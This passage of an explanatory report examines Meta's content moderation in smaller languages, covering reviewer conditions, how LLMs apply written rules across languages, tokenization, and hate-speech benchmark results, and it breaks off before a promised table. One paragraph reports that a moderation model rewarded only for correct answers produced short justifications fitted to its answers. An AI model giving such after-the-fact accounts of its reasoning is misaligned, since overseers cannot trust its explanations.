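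Better language coverage would not have solved all of Meta's moderation problems in India. APC cites a 2020 *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found Facebook had been reluctant to apply its hate-speech rules to several politicians from the ruling party. The company knew what those posts said. APC also describes a 2024 test in which investigators submitted 22 ads in Hindi, Gujarati, Kannada, Bengali and English that insulted Muslims or called for their elimination. Meta approved 14, then three more after small changes. APC does not give results by language, so it is unclear whether Meta did better in English.

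The evidence that Meta failed to detect hate and enforce its rules in India is clearer than the evidence of what those failures caused. APC and former employees plausibly argue that hate on Facebook has fuelled violence, but neither the missing classifiers nor the ads can be tied to a particular attack. In 2022, more than 20 organizations asked Meta to publish its full assessment of its effect on human rights in India, as it had done for Myanmar.

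### Four languages up close

All these cases involve conflict or riots. CDT, an American digital rights organization, studied more ordinary moderation in four languages. Over 18 months, its researchers surveyed 562 frequent social media users and interviewed 69 people, including moderators, company staff and creators. They also ran focus groups with 25 users in North Africa and discussions with 39 language technology experts. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the results.

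| Language | Speakers | People surveyed | Had content removed or restricted | What reviewers had to handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic | 100 million | 111 | 41% | Posts from any Arab country |
| Kiswahili | 80 million | 143 | 22% | Posts from across East Africa, plus English posts |
| Tamil | 80 million | 147 | 58% | Some posts machine-translated into English |
| Quechua | 10 million | 161 | 42% | Posts in all varieties of Quechua, plus Spanish posts |

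The survey shows how users felt about moderation, but it is a poor measure of how often moderators made mistakes. It covered several platforms, and people reported their own removals without anyone checking whether the posts had broken a rule. CDT's local partners, mostly digital rights groups, distributed the survey, so it may have reached more people with a grievance. Some of the Quechua speakers surveyed post only in Spanish, which may explain why 42% of the Quechua speakers reported removals when others found that Quechua posts often went unmoderated.

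The interviews are more informative about how reviewers got their work, and the accounts agree closely across languages. Companies tended to treat each language as a single unit, however much it varied. Elswah interviewed six current and former Arabic moderators, who might live in Tunisia but have to judge posts from the Gulf. The word "qar'a" means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. Confusing the two is harmless, but insults can also differ in meaning between countries. One moderator attributed most errors to not understanding the language.

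Nearly all the Kiswahili (Swahili) reviewers in Nairobi were Kenyan, partly because hiring Kenyans spared the vendors from arranging visas. *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) gives the example of "shoga", which can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya, so a Kenyan reviewer might mistake a Tanzanian's greeting for an insult. The reviewers who worked for Meta also handled English posts from countries as far away as Norway, so counting the Kiswahili reviewers overstates the time spent on Kiswahili.

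Reviewers who didn't understand a Tanzanian post could ask a quality analyst, who checked their decisions. But the analyst was Kenyan too and, according to one former moderator, might tell them to make a decision and discuss it later. If the decision turned out to be wrong, the reviewer lost points. But if the reviewer and the analyst misread a post in the same way, the company would have recorded the decision as correct. Meta uses reviewers' decisions to train and test its systems, so mistakes like this could end up in the training or test data.

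Companies recruited Tamil reviewers for their English, and some had to judge posts that software had translated into English without knowing the original language. Translation can easily remove slurs. A policy lead at an American social media company told the researchers that the company considered adapting enforcement to a particular language only in a crisis or under government pressure. Tamil speakers complained that platforms left up caste-based harassment because American rules did not mention caste. Tech Policy Press' *Lost in Translation* notes that Tamil also varies between countries, and that Sri Lankan Tamil has fewer resources than other dialects.

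Quechua is a family of related languages, some quite different from one another, and people spell the same word in several ways. One major social media company had no moderators who spoke indigenous languages until a few years ago. Former moderators said they worked from rules translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. They left some harmful posts up because the insults in them had no Spanish equivalent, so no clear rule applied. One company also machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish before reviewing them. Users noticed the gaps, and some switched to Quechua to say things they thought a platform would remove in Spanish.

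Adapting the rules to each place can cause other problems. TikTok let Kenyans, but not Tanzanians, post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant. It told Arabic-language reviewers to accept short sleeves on women in Tunisia but not in the Gulf. Reviewers often forgot which version applied, and such rules can stop people from challenging local customs. Meta mostly applied one set of rules everywhere, which was easier to learn but could suit a country poorly.

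A Tanzanian creator repeatedly reported a Facebook account that impersonated one of her relatives, but it stayed up for a month. She then emailed someone she knew at Meta, and the account was gone in under two hours. She thought Meta had been slow because the account was in Swahili, though she couldn't be sure. Meta's newer systems might well handle problems such as impersonation better than the old ones did.

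CDT's studies show that Meta could have reviewers for a language, and count it among its 80 languages, even when no one who spoke a post's dialect read that post. The studies can't be used to estimate how often reviewers made mistakes, because they rely on a few dozen moderators and staff who were willing to talk.

### The reviewers' conditions

The old system was also hard on its workers. Vendors advertised jobs in "customer service" or "data annotation", and some recruits to the Nairobi hub thought they were going to create content. Elswah's interviewees there said the training included little graphic material, so they learned what the job involved only after they started.

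Hellerstein interviewed an Ethiopian she calls Wabe, who had taught science at a university before he joined Sama. He earned less than two dollars an hour and had 60 to 70 seconds to judge each photo or video. In January 2022 he opened a livestream of a massacre in Ethiopia and recognized the victims as people he had grown up with. He asked for a five-minute break, and his supervisor refused. Moderators who know a conflict well enough to understand posts about it may also have friends and relatives in those posts.

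The pace must have also affected decisions. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. At 1,000 items in seven working hours, they had about 25 seconds for each. A Kenyan reviewer who was unsure of a Tanzanian phrase could not spend ten minutes finding out what it meant. Breaks were limited to one hour, including lunch and bathroom visits, and some reviewers skipped counselling to meet their targets.

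Reviewers in North Africa earned the equivalent of $400 to $600 a month, plus a possible $100 bonus, and some needed medication to sleep. Many left, and their replacements took a long time to learn the rules. High turnover probably does the most harm in languages with few reviewers, where one departure can remove much of a platform's knowledge of a dialect.

The problems weren't unique to Meta. *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (Chamisa, 2026) describes Bereket Tsegay, a moderator hired for TikTok who spent his days watching videos he didn't understand.

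In Kenya, reviewers formed a union, and more than 180 of them sued Meta and its contractors over pay, conditions and what they called unfair dismissal, after Sama withdrew and Meta gave the work to another vendor, Majorel. They sought $1.6 billion and alleged that Majorel had blacklisted them. Mediation failed in October 2023. These are claims in a lawsuit, but reviewers in several countries and at several vendors have given consistent accounts of the work. Sama's chief executive later expressed regret about taking the contract.

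There is a good case for changing this system. If software can remove a video of a beheading on its own, no reviewer has to watch it. But many of the failures came from how companies ran human review. They could have matched posts to reviewers by dialect, allowed more time for hard cases, and recruited in Tanzania as well as Kenya.

JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns posts to moderators from the same country, so Rwandans review Rwandan posts. It uses automation mainly for spam, insults and posts that many users have reported, and a moderator makes the final decision on the reported posts. Digital rights advocates praised the results to Elswah, but their praise is not a neutral test of accuracy. The site also has only about three million users, and its approach would cost far more at Facebook's size.

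Automation still requires some of this labour. Elswah and colleagues report that contractors increasingly label data to train the software that moderates posts. Annotators still have to look at violent and hateful material to produce those labels, and the accuracy of labels in Tanzanian Swahili depends on how well they know Tanzanians' use of the language.

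## How does a language model judge a post in a language with little training data?

An LLM depends less on labelled posts than a classifier does. It can apply a rule in a language with no labelled posts if it learned enough of that language from ordinary text. It can use what it learned about the rule in English, but English text doesn't teach it the local words that hateful posts often depend on.

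### Classifiers and their labels

To build a hate-speech classifier for Dagbani, Meta would first need people who read Dagbani to label thousands of posts as breaking the rule or not. Engineers would then adjust the classifier until its scores matched those labels as closely as possible. They would choose a threshold, such as the 0.95 for deletion in the earlier example, by testing the classifier on labelled posts they had not used to train it.

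The classifier learns which patterns of words go with which label without being given the rule itself, so if Meta changes the rule, people have to relabel posts. In the simplest version, each rule also needs its own set of labels in each language, so 20 rules in 80 languages would take 1,600 sets.

Violating posts are also hard to find. If one Dagbani post in 1,000 is hateful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten, which is too few to learn from. User reports and reviewers' past removals, where they exist, contain a higher share of violating posts.

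Researchers reduced the need for labels by training one model on many languages. Facebook's XLM-R (Conneau et al., *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, 2020) learned from web text in 100 languages by filling in missing words, a task that needs no labels. The researchers then used only English examples to train it to tell whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It got 89% right in English and 74% in Swahili, compared with 33% for random guessing in either language. Using skills learned in one language to do a task in another is called cross-lingual transfer.

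Cross-lingual transfer is now an ordinary commercial feature. According to Microsoft's *Language support*, customers of one of its language tools can train a model entirely in English and use it in French, German, Mandarin, Japanese or Korean. If the model does badly in a language, Microsoft advises adding examples in that language. All five of those languages have plenty of text online. XLM-R learned from about 300 gigabytes of English but only 1.6 gigabytes of Swahili and no Dagbani.

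Meta's Few-Shot Learner, from 2021, needed few or no labelled examples of a new rule because Meta also trained it on a short written description of the rule. Before that, Meta had trained it on general text and then on posts the company had labelled over the years. The system judged whether a post implied a sentence such as "this is hate speech". Meta said the system cut the time needed to enforce a new rule from months to weeks.

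### Giving the model the rule

An LLM receives the written rule as part of its input each time it judges a post. Others besides Meta are also moving to LLMs for moderation. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how LLMs moderate slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, describes the retirement of Perspective API, a widely used moderation tool, as part of this shift.

The most detailed public account of Meta's method is in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Meta staff. Their prompt combines an instruction, the rule and the content. It can also include the poster's account name, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The model works through the rule step by step in writing, then returns an answer with a probability that the post breaks the rule.

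The prompt for the Dagbani post about rats might contain the post itself, the country (Ghana) and the Hateful Conduct rule in English. The steps could be to check whether the post is about people, targets them for their ethnicity, and compares them to animals. If Meta changed the rule, it could edit the prompt the same day.

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Turk, 2026) argues, however, that a prompt alone cannot fully control a model's behaviour. If the written rule did not cover reclaimed slurs, for example, the model's answer would depend on what it learned from its training data, which for most LLMs was mainly English text.

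LLMs also need thresholds. Liu and colleagues chose theirs using a separate set of labelled posts, much as engineers do for a classifier. A threshold set mostly on English posts could be too strict or too lenient in Dagbani, and Meta would need labelled Dagbani posts to find out.

Getting a useful probability out of an LLM was difficult. The model had usually settled on an answer while reasoning, so the probabilities bunched up near 0 and 1. On one task, when the researchers set the threshold so that 90% of flagged posts broke the rule, the model found only 5% of violations. When they had it give a first answer, check specific facts (such as whether the post contained a link) and answer again, that figure rose to 59%.

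The model's written reasoning is also an unreliable record of how it reached its answer. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and it increasingly produced justifications to fit the answer. They got better explanations by also rewarding length and quality. The problem may be worse for small languages, because a fluent English explanation of a Dagbani post can look convincing to an employee who can't read the post.

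### Why the rule carries over

An LLM can apply a rule across languages partly because it represents the same idea similarly in each. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the internal activity representing smallness and opposites was the same in all three languages, and separate parts of the model handled the output language.

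A model that learned from English text that comparing people to rats is dehumanizing can apply this to the Dagbani post if the Dagbani word for "rat" activates the same internal representation as the English one. For that to happen, the training data must include the Dagbani word often enough, in contexts that show what it means. The experiment used English, French and Chinese, which have far more text than Dagbani, so it doesn't show how well this works for small languages.

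Labels still help, but an LLM may need few of them. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to the same post and training makes the better ones more likely. Their models, trained on a few hundred examples, often matched or beat models trained the usual way on tens of thousands of labelled posts. On one task, 61 well-chosen examples worked as well as all 677.

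This sounds ideal for a language with hardly any labels, but it depends on the model being right some of the time. The training score for each answer is

(reward − average reward of the group) ÷ spread of rewards in the group.

If five of eight answers are correct, the correct ones score above average and become more likely. If all eight are wrong, they get the same reward for accuracy, so none scores above average for it. Other parts of the reward, such as the one for clear reasoning, can still differ, but the model doesn't learn the right answer from them.

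The 61 examples were posts on which the model had given conflicting answers. Leaving out the posts it always got wrong made little difference. In another test, the training raised the share of correct answers from 72% to 82%. The gain seemed to come mostly from the model more consistently giving right answers it could already produce. Liu and colleagues don't report results by language. But if the same holds for Dagbani, a few hundred labels could train a model to apply Meta's rule to words it has already learned, but would probably do little to help it recognize a slur that wasn't in its training data.

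### One post, judged directly and in translation

Suppose Meta removes the post about rats by the man in northern Ghana, and he switches to a local slur. In this invented example, people in his district call the same ethnic group "grain birds", after a small bird that eats their crops. He writes, in Dagbani with a few English words, "The grain birds are back in the market. Harvest is near, so chase them out."

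One option is to give the LLM the original post. A model that learned very little Dagbani would recognize the English words and guess at the rest. A model that learned more would read the post literally, as a remark about birds. It might well connect the word only with a bird and miss the slur, because that is what the word meant in its training text.

But the model still has the original word, and it may have other clues. The post talks about chasing birds out of a market, which people don't usually need to do because of a harvest. The man's recent posts might also use the same word beside the name of the ethnic group. If someone told Meta about the slur, Meta could add a line to the prompt explaining what "grain birds" means in that district. The model could use that explanation immediately, whereas a classifier would need new labelled examples.

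The other option is to translate the post into English and judge the translation. The translation might read, "The birds are back in the market. It's almost harvest time, so drive them away." This is a fine literal translation and breaks no rule, but it loses the post's meaning. The model that judges the English text is unlikely to recover that meaning because it never receives the Dagbani word. If the translation said "pests", the model might flag the post, but it might also flag a farmer's complaint about actual birds.

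Translation would work better for the first post because "rats" is an insult in English too, so the comparison keeps its meaning. This is consistent with the Quechua moderators' trouble with insults that had no Spanish equivalent.

There is still a good case for translation. Many harmful posts are plain threats with no local slang, and a model that is much better at English than at Dagbani might judge these more accurately from a decent translation. Staff who don't read the language can also check a translation, though they will miss whatever it left out. A system could give the model both the original and the translation, which would keep any slur the translation left out but take slightly more computation. Meta does not appear to have explained which approach its systems use, or whether this varies by language.

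### Where the language gets lost

How well a model judges a post depends on how much of the language it learned, and for many languages the training text is both scarce and poor in quality. For *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer and colleagues checked samples from 205 web collections, each meant to be in a single language. At least 15 contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half the sentences were acceptable.

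Some of the text also comes from translation software. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson et al., 2024) found that machine translation makes up a large part of all web text in languages with few resources. A model can learn grammar and common words from a translated page, but also the software's mistakes. The page probably won't contain a slur from one district of Ghana, because the English original didn't have it.

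Next, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into the tokens that an LLM works with, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. It picks them from a fixed list that developers build from sample text. Strings that are common in the sample get their own entries, so "market" is usually one token. A word that is rare in the sample breaks into several tokens, and in the worst case into individual bytes, the units in which computers store text. In the most common text format, an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two, and an Amharic, Burmese or Hindi character three.

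*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. The differences between languages are smaller with newer tokenizers. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it published token counts for one short greeting, and the ratios in this table are calculated from those counts.

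| Language | Tokens, older tokenizer | Compared with English | Tokens, newer tokenizer | Compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 1.0 | 24 | 1.0 |
| Arabic | 53 | 2.0 | 26 | 1.1 |
| Hindi | 90 | 3.3 | 31 | 1.3 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 5.4 | 33 | 1.4 |
| Telugu | 159 | 5.9 | 45 | 1.9 |

The cost of running a model rises with the number of tokens, but for moderation the increase may be smaller than these ratios because the prompt also includes the rule. Suppose the rule takes 2,000 tokens and a short post takes 40 in English. Even with the older tokenizer, the same post in Telugu would take about 236, making the whole prompt only 10% longer. For a video transcript that takes 2,000 tokens in English, the Telugu prompt would be about three and a half times as long as the English one.

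The effect on meaning is probably more serious. Dagbani uses the Latin alphabet with a few extra letters, so its ratio is probably lower than Telugu's was, but its words still tend to break into fragments that a model has rarely processed together. This makes their meaning harder to learn from a small amount of text.

Informal spelling adds to the problem. Someone typing Dagbani on a phone may write "e" and "o" for the letters "ɛ" and "ɔ", which changes the tokens. XLM-R's training data included Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu in Latin letters because the web has a good deal of text written that way, but there is much less such text in smaller languages.

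LLMs may be better suited than older systems to posts that mix languages, since they can process the whole post without first assigning it to one language. A translation system may have to choose one, and if it labels the man's post as English, it might leave the Dagbani phrase for "grain birds" untranslated. The model would then at least receive the original slur.

A model can miss new slang in any language because its training data ends at some date. Meta says its systems can understand code words that change quickly, but hasn't explained whether they do so through frequent retraining, notes in the prompt or some other method. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* warns that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm and coded language. A model can at least learn a new English insult from the many people who discuss it online, but a slur used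 in one Ghanaian district may never be explained publicly.

Speech in a video has to be converted to text first, unless the model can process audio directly. Meta said its speech recognition models got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of their 1,600 or more languages. At an error rate of 10%, a five-letter word has about a 41% chance of containing a mistake, if each letter is equally likely to be wrong, independently of the others. People can usually still follow the transcript, but a mistake in a slur may leave the model with a different word or a meaningless one.

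### Which models Meta uses

Meta has published little about the models that now do this work, so most of what outsiders know comes from the press. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* summarizes a *Financial Times* report that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. According to the report, the training data included reviewers' past decisions on appeals. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, another summary, also mentions training on past decisions, but neither article makes clear whether Gemini, Muse Spark or both were trained this way.

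Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 (*Introducing Muse Spark*), 20 days after it announced the new language coverage. Meta could already have been using the model internally when it made the announcement, but the 98% claim may well describe systems that ran on Gemini. Two models can differ a great deal in which small languages they handle well, so Meta would need to test every language again after switching models. It does not appear to have said whether it did, or whether the 98% figure still holds.

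It is also unclear which languages Muse Spark learned. By 10 July 2026, Meta had not published a full inventory of its training data or a description of its tokenizer, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*. In October, Meta released a version that anyone can download. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) focuses on coding and on long tasks that the model carries out by itself, and does not list languages. Unsloth's copy of the model, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, has only the language tag "English", but such tags are for searching and are weak evidence of what was in the training data.

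More detail is available about Muse Glimmer, a smaller model in the same family. Hugging Face's *Optime 30B*, which seems to reproduce Meta's own description, says that Muse Glimmer was trained on data in more than 100 languages and that its tokenizer has about 200,000 entries. The newer OpenAI tokenizer in the table is about the same size, so Muse Glimmer's may split text about as evenly across languages, depending on the text Meta used to build it.

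A hundred languages is also about how many Meta would need to reach 98% of people online, using Google's way of counting. This may be a coincidence, since Meta has not linked Muse Glimmer to moderation. But if Muse Spark had similar training data, the 98% could just be the share of people online who speak the languages in that data.

Liu and colleagues' paper doesn't settle any of this. They used real moderation tasks from Meta's platforms, but ran their experiments on small versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These versions had seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 816 billion in Muse Spark Open. The paper is good evidence of how Meta's researchers approach moderation, but weaker evidence of how the deployed systems perform.

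Anyone with enough computing power can now run Muse Spark Open on Dagbani text, count the tokens and test whether it can apply Meta's published rules. The system that judges posts on Facebook may have had further training on reviewers' decisions, so it could do better or worse than the open model.

### Labels and evaluators

If Meta does train LLMs on past decisions, they too would have few training examples in languages with few reviewers. At 700 posts a day each, two reviewers make about 350,000 decisions a year and 200 make about 35 million. If one decision in 1,000 leads to an appeal that a person decides, that gives 350 examples for the language with two reviewers and 35,000 for the language with 200. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that 350 examples could help considerably with a single rule. Spread across 20 rules, they come to fewer than 18 each, and a language with no reviewers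 has no examples.

The existing decisions are a skewed sample. People in Ghana who don't know they can appeal, or don't expect it to help, produce no examples. Appeals against removals can teach a model which posts it should have left up, but not which hateful posts everyone missed. And if a Dagbani speaker reported "grain birds" and a reviewer from elsewhere took it literally, a model trained on that decision would learn that the slur is harmless.

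Meta's promise of more capacity "in any language" is therefore only partly convincing, because extra computers don't produce reliable Dagbani labels. Labelling is slow even when a company has the staff, according to Liu and colleagues. Policy specialists label a few hundred examples, then expert reviewers train for a couple of months before producing a few hundred labels a week. Getting from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much. Meta would first have to find experts who read Dagbani.

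Meta could get more labelled examples in Dagbani by translating labelled English posts or having an LLM write new ones. That might help a model recognize ordinary threats, but the translated examples would contain English insults put into Dagbani, so they would leave out insults like "grain birds".

Meta also needs people to check the results. News Sniffer's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents*, a copy of a *Guardian* report, describes a program in which experts review decisions by moderators and software and give each language an accuracy score. The program covered English, Spanish, Arabic and Thai, among others. Scoring some Hebrew decisions was "unfeasible", according to Meta's documents, because of an "absence of translation". Meta would probably find this kind of review harder to arrange for Dagbani.

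Meta says it tracks every model's accuracy after deployment. It also plans to strengthen a team with "deep expertise in applying our standards and policies", which doesn't necessarily include expertise in languages.

Checking removals in Dagbani shouldn't require a large team. If about 90% of removals are correct, a random sample of roughly 400 is enough to estimate precision to within three percentage points. One careful reader could check them in a week or two. Measuring recall takes far more work. If one post in 1,000 is hateful, someone who knows what "grain birds" means would have to read about 100,000 random posts to find 100 hateful ones and see how many the system had caught. At 1,000 posts a day, that would take one person 100 working days.

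## How well do language models moderate in smaller languages?

The best LLMs recognize plainly worded hate speech in Indonesian or Tamil about as well as they do in Singapore's variety of English, but independent tests show much weaker results in several African languages. No model tested on random posts from a real platform was accurate enough to remove hate speech by itself, even in widely spoken languages. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these tests, and none of the main tests included Dagbani.

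### One day on Twitter

The most realistic test is *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), which uses a sample of 540,000 tweets from a single day, 21 September 2022. The sample covers eight languages, with extra English tweets from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet under Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. The researchers then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and widely used older classifiers.

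The definition of hate speech given to GPT-5.1 mentioned describing a group as animals, so it would have covered the Dagbani post about rats. The model found a large share of the hateful tweets, but only a small share of the tweets it flagged were hateful. Detection was particularly poor in non-European languages.

The older classifiers give each tweet a score, so the researchers could calculate average precision. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model ranks hateful tweets above the rest. A random ranking would get about 0.003, because only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. The best classifier got 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English, 0.08 in Arabic and Indonesian, and 0.02 in Turkish. English has far more training data than French, so the amount of data can't be the only factor.

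None of the eight is a small language. The researchers chose only languages that already had a public hate speech dataset, and models would presumably do worse in languages without one.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same day, shows how much the choice of test matters. It tested classifiers and two small LLMs. Average precision was 87% on short sentences written to check particular skills, 40% on datasets from earlier research, and 9% on the day's tweets. On those tweets, the best model for each language averaged 23% in the five European languages and 9% in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish.

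The results for Nigeria also depended on the definition of hate speech. In HateDay, a classifier trained on Nigerian tweets had an average precision of 31% for Nigeria, against 9% for Perspective API, a general-purpose tool. In the 2026 study, Perspective did best on Nigerian tweets, with an average precision of 5%. HateDay counted attacks on political groups as hate speech, but the 2026 study followed Twitter's policy and did not. This difference probably explains much of the fall, though both samples contained few hateful Nigerian tweets.

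### Why rare violations cause so many mistakes

A model can be right about nearly every post and still be wrong about most of the posts it removes. Precision depends on recall, on the share of harmless posts the model wrongly flags, and on how common violations are:

precision = (violating share × recall) ÷ (violating share × recall + harmless share × wrongly flagged share).

Suppose a million posts include 1,000 violations. A model that removes 80% of the violations and wrongly removes 0.1% of the other 999,000 posts makes 800 correct removals and 999 wrong ones, so 44% of its removals are correct. If it wrongly removes 0.5% of those other posts, it makes 4,995 wrong removals, and the share that are correct falls to 14%.

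If a model wrongly removes 0.1% of harmless posts in English and 0.5% in Dagbani, it is right about 99.9% of the harmless English posts and 99.5% of the Dagbani ones. Despite this small difference in accuracy, people who post in Dagbani would lose five times as many harmless posts per million.

The table repeats the calculation for other shares of violating posts, keeping recall at 80%. The second row uses the tweets from 2022. The third uses *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), which found that 2.7% of random posts on Bluesky, a smaller social network, were unsafe under the platform's rules.

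| Share of posts that violate | Precision if 0.1% of harmless posts are flagged | If 0.5% are flagged | If 5% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 44% | 14% | 2% |
| 0.29% (hateful tweets) | 70% | 32% | 4% |
| 2.7% (unsafe Bluesky posts) | 96% | 82% | 31% |
| 50% (an evenly split test set) | 99.9% | 99% | 94% |

A model that wrongly flags one harmless post in 20 looks very good on a test set where half the posts are violations. On a sample like the 2022 tweets, about 24 in 25 flags would be wrong. This is a large part of why scores on test sentences and on real tweets differ so much.

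Some kinds of harmless post are also harder for classifiers to tell from hate speech. Among the tweets that classifiers scored as most hateful, 38% were merely offensive, such as those that swore at someone without attacking a protected group. Others quoted hate speech to discuss it. Both kinds are far more common on a real platform than in most test sets.

Meta could raise the threshold for Dagbani, though it would then miss more violations, or have the model judge only posts that users have reported. If 10,000 reported posts include the 1,000 violations, wrongly flagging 0.5% of the other 9,000 would lead to only 45 wrong removals, and precision would be 95%. In practice the error rate would probably be higher, because reported posts tend to be harder to judge, and this approach misses violations that nobody reports.

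Models are more useful for choosing which posts people should read. In the 2026 study, the 3.2% of tweets that classifiers scored highest included about half of all hateful tweets. Out of a million tweets, a reviewer would read 32,000 and find around 1,450 hateful ones, or one in 22, compared with one in 345 when reading at random.

### Test sentences in Southeast Asia

Models do much better on short, clear sentences. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) contains 13,579 test cases in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The researchers started from 655 English templates, such as a threat with a blank for the target group. Translators working with LLMs translated these into each language, and local experts chose the groups and slurs to insert. Three native speakers checked each case, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed.

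They also used about 11,000 similar cases in Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. They tested 12 models, four of which are in the table. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number. A perfect model gets 100, and a model with 90% precision and 45% recall gets 60.

| Language | o3 | Gemini | Gemma | Pangea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 89.0 | 84.6 | 80.4 | 68.3 |
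| Vietnamese | 87.6 | 79.8 | 83.1 | 73.9 |
| Tamil | 86.0 | 81.1 | 78.4 | 56.8 |
| Malay | 85.9 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 67.4 |
| Mandarin | 83.3 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Singlish | 83.1 | 79.9 | 74.5 | 64.2 |
| Tagalog | 82.6 | 78.5 | 77.3 | 53.8 |
| Thai | 80.2 | 76.5 | 76.6 | 57.1 |

OpenAI's o3 did best in every language. It scored higher in Tamil than in Singlish, and at most three points lower in the other languages. This is good evidence that a strong LLM can recognize plain hate speech well beyond English, though the test didn't include standard English for comparison, and Singlish and Mandarin had extra cases with deliberately disguised spelling.

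Pangea, an open model designed for many languages, did worst in Tagalog, which its developers had left out of its main training data. Training it further on labelled social media posts raised its Tagalog score by 14 points, but the same training lowered Gemma's Mandarin score by 12 points.

The models did well on direct threats and slurs but poorly on counter-speech, in which someone quotes or mentions a hateful remark to condemn it. If the man in Ghana had quoted the insult about rats to criticize it, this weakness could have led to the removal of his post. The models also did poorly on negation, as in a sentence that denies a hateful claim, and on slang, which is less common in translated templates than in real posts.

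A strong result in one system doesn't carry over to another. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a moderation classifier for Singapore that scored 88.1 in Singlish but 66.6 in Tamil. The researchers also tried it with other companies' software for converting text into numbers. One version scored 61.1 in Singlish and 3.8 in Tamil, so it barely worked in Tamil. An average over all posts in Singapore could easily hide this failure.

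### Written rules in African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to Meta's approach of giving a model a written rule. It covers Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. It began with questions that 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries had written to draw harmful answers from a chatbot. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for each question the researchers used, and other LLMs wrote conversations in which a chatbot followed or broke those rules. The researchers then used Google Translate to put the rules and conversations into the ten languages.

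The 15 models had to decide whether the chatbot had broken the rules. DeepSeek-3.1 had an F1 score of 98 when everything was in English and 83 when the conversation was in an African language but the rules were in English. It scored 81, the highest of any model, when both were in the African language. Across the same three settings, Llama-3.3, an older Meta model, fell from 99 to 88 to 77, and an OpenAI model designed for applying safety rules fell from 95 to 81 to 52.

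Eleven of the 15 models did better when the rules stayed in English. This suggests that Meta would get better results by keeping its Community Standards in English in the prompt, even for posts in Ewe. The translated rules were often poor, though, especially in Igbo. The researchers discarded the worst ones, but bad translation may still explain some of the difference.

Error rates also varied widely around the average for the ten languages. When everything was translated, the models with results reported by language were wrong on 24% of cases in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. When the rules were in English, the error rate was 19% in Swahili and 41% in Ewe, which is spoken in Ghana. If about half the cases broke a rule, random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so some of these results are not much better than guessing.

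Even an F1 of about 80 is much too low for automatic removal. On a test split evenly between violating and acceptable posts, a model with that score could find 80% of the violations and wrongly flag 20% of the acceptable posts. At those rates, a million posts containing 1,000 violations would produce 800 correct flags and almost 200,000 wrong ones. Meta would have to set a far stricter threshold.

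This test is only a rough guide to moderation on Facebook. It used conversations with a chatbot rather than posts, and native speakers checked samples of the translations in only four languages. Clumsy translation could make the task harder than judging real Hausa, but text translated from English also lacks local slurs like "grain birds", which could make it easier.

Many multilingual safety tests have this weakness. PolyGuard, a widely used one, has about 29,000 items in 17 languages, none of them African. All the items were translated from English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) used PolyGuard to test a new safety classifier, and warns that a strong score in English can hide a sharp drop in other languages.

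Models do better on general language tests. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.0 could identify the topic of a text in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic about as well as in English. But a model can recognize that a post is about ethnic politics and still miss a slur in it.

### Tweets from fifteen African languages

The best evidence on real posts by people in Africa is from early 2025. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected tweets in 15 languages and had at least three native speakers label each one as hateful, abusive or neutral. They compared GPT-4o, then one of the leading LLMs, with classifiers they trained on the labelled tweets.

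The table gives results for nine of the 15 languages. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The classifier was trained on all 15 languages at once, and GPT-4o had 20 labelled examples in its prompt.

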